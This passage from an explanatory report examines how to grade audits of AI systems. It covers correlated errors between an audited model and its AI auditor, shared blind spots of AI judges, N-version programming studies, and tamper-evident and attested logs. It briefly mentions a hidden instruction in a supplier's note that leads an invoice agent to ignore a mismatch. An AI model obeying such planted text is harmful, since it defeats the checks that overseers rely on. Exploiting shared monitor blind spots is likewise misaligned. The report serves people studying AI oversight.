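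For evidence, the ranking program's written explanation of why it rejected someone scores 0, and a log on the provider's own server scores 1. The two higher grades need special records, described below. An opinion that rests on several records gets the evidence grade of the weakest one.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores. If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor uses the audited company's own model and relies on the system's output about itself, the scores are 3, 0 and 0, so the overall grade is 0. An AI system may gather evidence, but a named person must sign the opinion and have the authority to withhold it. For high-risk systems, Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest a score of at least 2 on every scale. A provider that assesses its ranking program with its own staff, as the EU AI Act allows, could not reach 2 on the control scale.

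### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose the ranking program fails to recognise a qualified applicant with probability pA, and the auditing agent, reading the same application, fails with probability pB. If their errors are independent, both miss the applicant with probability pA·pB, which is 4% when each miss rate is 20%.

If they tend to err on the same applicants, the chance is higher. Statisticians measure this tendency with the correlation ρ. For two yes-or-no events, ρ is the chance that both happen, minus pA·pB, divided by √(pA(1−pA)pB(1−pB)). Rearranging gives:

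Chance that both miss = pA·pB + ρ√(pA(1−pA)pB(1−pB))

With both miss rates at 0.2, the square root is 0.16.

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Share of the program's misses that the agent catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A test of the agent alone would give the same 20% miss rate in all three cases. The provider can distinguish the cases only by testing the agent on applications that the program got wrong.

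Adding more agents helps less than one might expect. If each of n agents misses with probability p, and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average verdict is p(1−p)/n × [1 + (n−1)ρ]. A smaller group of independent agents would have the variance p(1−p) divided by its size. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of auditors:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, five agents count as 1.67 independent agents, and a hundred count as 1.98. However many agents are added, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is two in this case.

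This formula describes how much information an average contains, but it does not determine how many faults every reviewer misses, which matters more if a single warning is enough to start an investigation. Ghanem and Al-Bander first assumed that shared technology creates some faults that no reviewer using it can detect. With a 10% miss rate and a correlation of about 0.44, nine reviewers would then all miss 4.6% of faults, and adding more would barely help. Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, pointed out that the same correlation could arise because some faults are harder to detect than others. In that case, nine reviewers would all miss only 0.9% of faults. Testing reviewers in pairs cannot distinguish these explanations, so researchers need to test panels of at least three.

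### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. They hoped to make critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on the output. This approach assumed that separate teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

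The researchers then ran every program on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. According to the published statistics, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times if they had failed independently. This actually happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer after rounding. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Programs from both universities failed on the same inputs, so shared teaching does not explain the pattern. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also warned that they had tested one small program,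 and did not conclude that voting was useless.

This weakens the case for treating unrelated technology as proof of independence. The students' programs shared no code, yet their failures were correlated. An auditor graded 3 for technology could likewise miss the same difficult case as the ranking program. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this, but their model sets the correlation to zero when two systems share no components.

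Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies. Some of the 48 programs they accepted failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many had used the wrong circle in the same geometric test. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting removes mistakes unique to one program much better than mistakes that several programs share.

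Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a larger test, reported in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave 224 programming problems to twelve models. Voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, or 44% of the improvement possible if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. Mixing models therefore helped, but far less than five independent solutions would have.

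### AI judges that agree when they are wrong

Developers already use language models to judge the work of other models, which is close to what an auditing agent does. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A provider that replaces its auditing agent with a more accurate one may therefore make the agent's errors more like those of the audited system.

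When the researchers used one model to mark another's answers, it scored weaker models too highly because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often larger for models from the same company. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI judges in medicine, also warns that blind spots common to a model family can make a system look better than it is.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. When each employer picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each employer had instead chosen its interviewees at random, independently of the others, the figure would be 0.3%. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but a qualified person whom one model underrates gains little from applying to an employer that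 uses another.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for the effective number to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Some of the questions divided the human annotators, but the judges' errors were also correlated on questions that people found easy. Kohli estimated that panels of people had about twice as many effective votes.

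The same study casts doubt on using the supplier's name as a measure of independence. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between two models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies.

A different type of AI may not solve the problem either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models with classifiers that return only probabilities and write no text. On one classifier's most confident errors, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these may not be real errors, because the AI judges were mostly stricter than the human raters, who may have followed unwritten conventions. But an auditor that did not know those conventions would have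 the same trouble.

### Tamper-evident logs and attested records

Rewritten evidence can mislead even an auditor with completely different technology. A log is tamper-evident if any later change to it leaves a mismatch that an outsider can detect. Such a log relies on digests, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing one character of a file changes its digest, and finding another file with the same digest is practically impossible.

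Suppose the provider's quarterly review finds a selection ratio of 0.74. The provider calculates a digest of the result, combines it with the digests of the day's other records, and sends the combined digest to an outside witness. If someone later changes 0.74 to 0.84, the records no longer produce the digest the witness holds. The witness never needs to see the applications. The same method would preserve the date and value of a threshold that a company later lowered.

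Browsers and websites already use such logs for the certificates that show a website is genuine. Laurie (2013) explains in *Certificate Transparency* that anyone who holds a log's signed timestamp can later demand proof that the log contains the entry. If the log's operator cannot supply the proof, that is evidence of a fault. The digests form a Merkle tree, in which a computer combines them in pairs until one remains, so an outsider can check one entry among a million with about 20 digests. The tree can also be used to prove that the current log still contains everything in an earlier version, according to *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards.

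A company can still invent a result before filing it in a witnessed log. Attested records, the highest grade, address this problem by having a protected part of a processor run the evaluation program and sign a statement identifying the code and settings that produced the result. The auditor compares that statement with the code the provider was supposed to run. The comparison shows which program ran but not whether it was a good evaluation, and it fails if an attacker breaks the hardware's protection. The AI Act's logging duty requires neither witnessed logs nor attested records.

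### A genuine record can be incomplete

None of these techniques shows that a record covers everything it should. Ghanem and Al-Bander learned this from Certisyn, a company that verifies digital records and had applied their scheme to its own work. Its software read the contents of 3,413 public internet addresses and calculated a digest for each. The company excluded 82 because the software might have read only part of the content. In 74 cases it had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. Such a digest is correct, and an auditor could verify it at the highest evidence grade, but it covers only the beginning of the file.

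The ranking program could have the same problem. Its attested log might contain 2,000 men and 1,800 women because another 200 women applied through a form that the logging software did not cover. The selection ratio would then be wrong even though every entry in the log was genuine.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore added a declaration of scope to each important record. It states whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the recorder left out and why. Without this declaration, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part observed. The declaration does not affect the grade, because a record's completeness does not show whether it was forged or altered. A provider could still make a false declaration, but an outsider can compare the stated population with the employer's count of applications received.

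### Where the 5.9% figure comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate their scheme with an AI agent that compares invoices with orders and delivery notes. The company's internal audit team checks the agent's work with a second agent on the same model, using ordinary logs. The scores are 1, 0 and 1. They calculate that this audit would find and report 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed but such logs could reveal.

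The figure comes from a model, not a field test, and it depends on three assumptions:

- each agent misses 10% of faults;
- 90% of those misses have a cause that affects both agents;
- the internal team reports 60% of what the second agent finds.

Under the first two assumptions, both agents miss 9% of all faults for a shared reason. They also both miss a few others by coincidence, so the second agent catches only 9.9% of the faults the first one missed. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 5.9%. Out of 1,000 faults the first agent missed, the second would find 99 and the company would hear about 59.

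The result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% if the shared part is between 80% and 95% and the reporting rate is between 40% and 80%. The calculation also does not count faults the human auditors find themselves, so it does not estimate how well a real audit department would do. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting such figures as expected detection rates.

The assumed benefit of changing models needs particular care. The proposal sets the shared part of the misses at 90% for the same model, 70% for another version of it, 46% for another supplier's model and 5% for the top grade. Only the 46% comes from AI measurements. The proposal derives it from Kohli's panel by rounding the effective number down to two, which implies a correlation of 0.44. Kohli measured the same correlation between models from the same company, so by the same calculation another version of the model should also be near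 46%, and switching suppliers would bring little improvement. Auditors at grade 1 may also share tools and hosting, which could justify a higher figure, but nobody has measured the effect of this sharing.

### When the lowest grade misleads

The argument for counting only the lowest grade is that someone who wants an undeserved good report needs just one weakness to exploit. A dependent auditor can sign anything, an auditor with the same blind spot sees nothing wrong, and false records can support any conclusion. Averaging the grades would hide such a weakness. In the model, the average overstated an audit's worst-case performance in 92% of the 64 possible combinations, and the lowest grade did so in 27%.

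Ranking audits by their lowest grade can still put them in the wrong order. The table gives the share of missed faults that each audit would find and report, for the type of fault it handles worst.

| Audit | Control, technology, evidence | Lowest grade | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested minimum for high-risk systems | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| Internal team, unrelated technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
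| Auditor appointed by a regulator, unrelated technology, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |

The internal team gets a grade below the suggested minimum but reports more of the missed faults than an outside firm. It reports only 60% of what it finds, compared with 90% for the firm, but its technology finds 85.9% of the missed faults, compared with 50.9%. The scheme can't account for this tradeoff because it grades control and technology on separate scales, and a 2 on one need not be worth the same as a 2 on the other.

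However, the internal team's advantage depends on the 5% assumed for unrelated technology. A program with fixed rules can find a duplicate invoice, but it may overlook a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that makes the first agent ignore a mismatch. If the team uses AI models from other suppliers to find such faults, and those models share 46% of their misses with the first agent, the team's result falls to 30.6% and the lowest grade ranks the two audits correctly. The studies of AI judges make this less optimistic figure more plausible.

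The regulator's auditor scores zero because one of the faults in the model is an employee rewriting the log, which an auditor cannot detect from ordinary logs. The same auditor would be among the best at finding honest mistakes. The lowest grade is therefore a sensible warning where someone may be cheating, as at PIP, but a poor guide to how many accidental errors an audit will find. The grades also do not cover the choice of definition, which mattered greatly in the sepsis case.

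The model also leaves out false alarms, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would do perfectly. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask auditors who have measured their own performance to report their false alarm rate as well. They also require every report to give all three grades. A reader could then see that the internal team is weak on control and the regulator's auditor is weak on evidence, although both have an overall grade of 1.

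A provider can measure the correlation instead of assuming it. It could plant 100 known faults in test applications and count which ones the ranking program and the auditing agent each miss. If each misses 20, including 12 that both miss, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16 = 0.5, whichever companies supplied the models. With only 100 faults the estimate would be rough, and the provider would have to repeat the test whenever either model changed. Ghanem and Al-Bander call for a larger experiment of this kind, with auditors at every technology grade, but nobody has run it yet.
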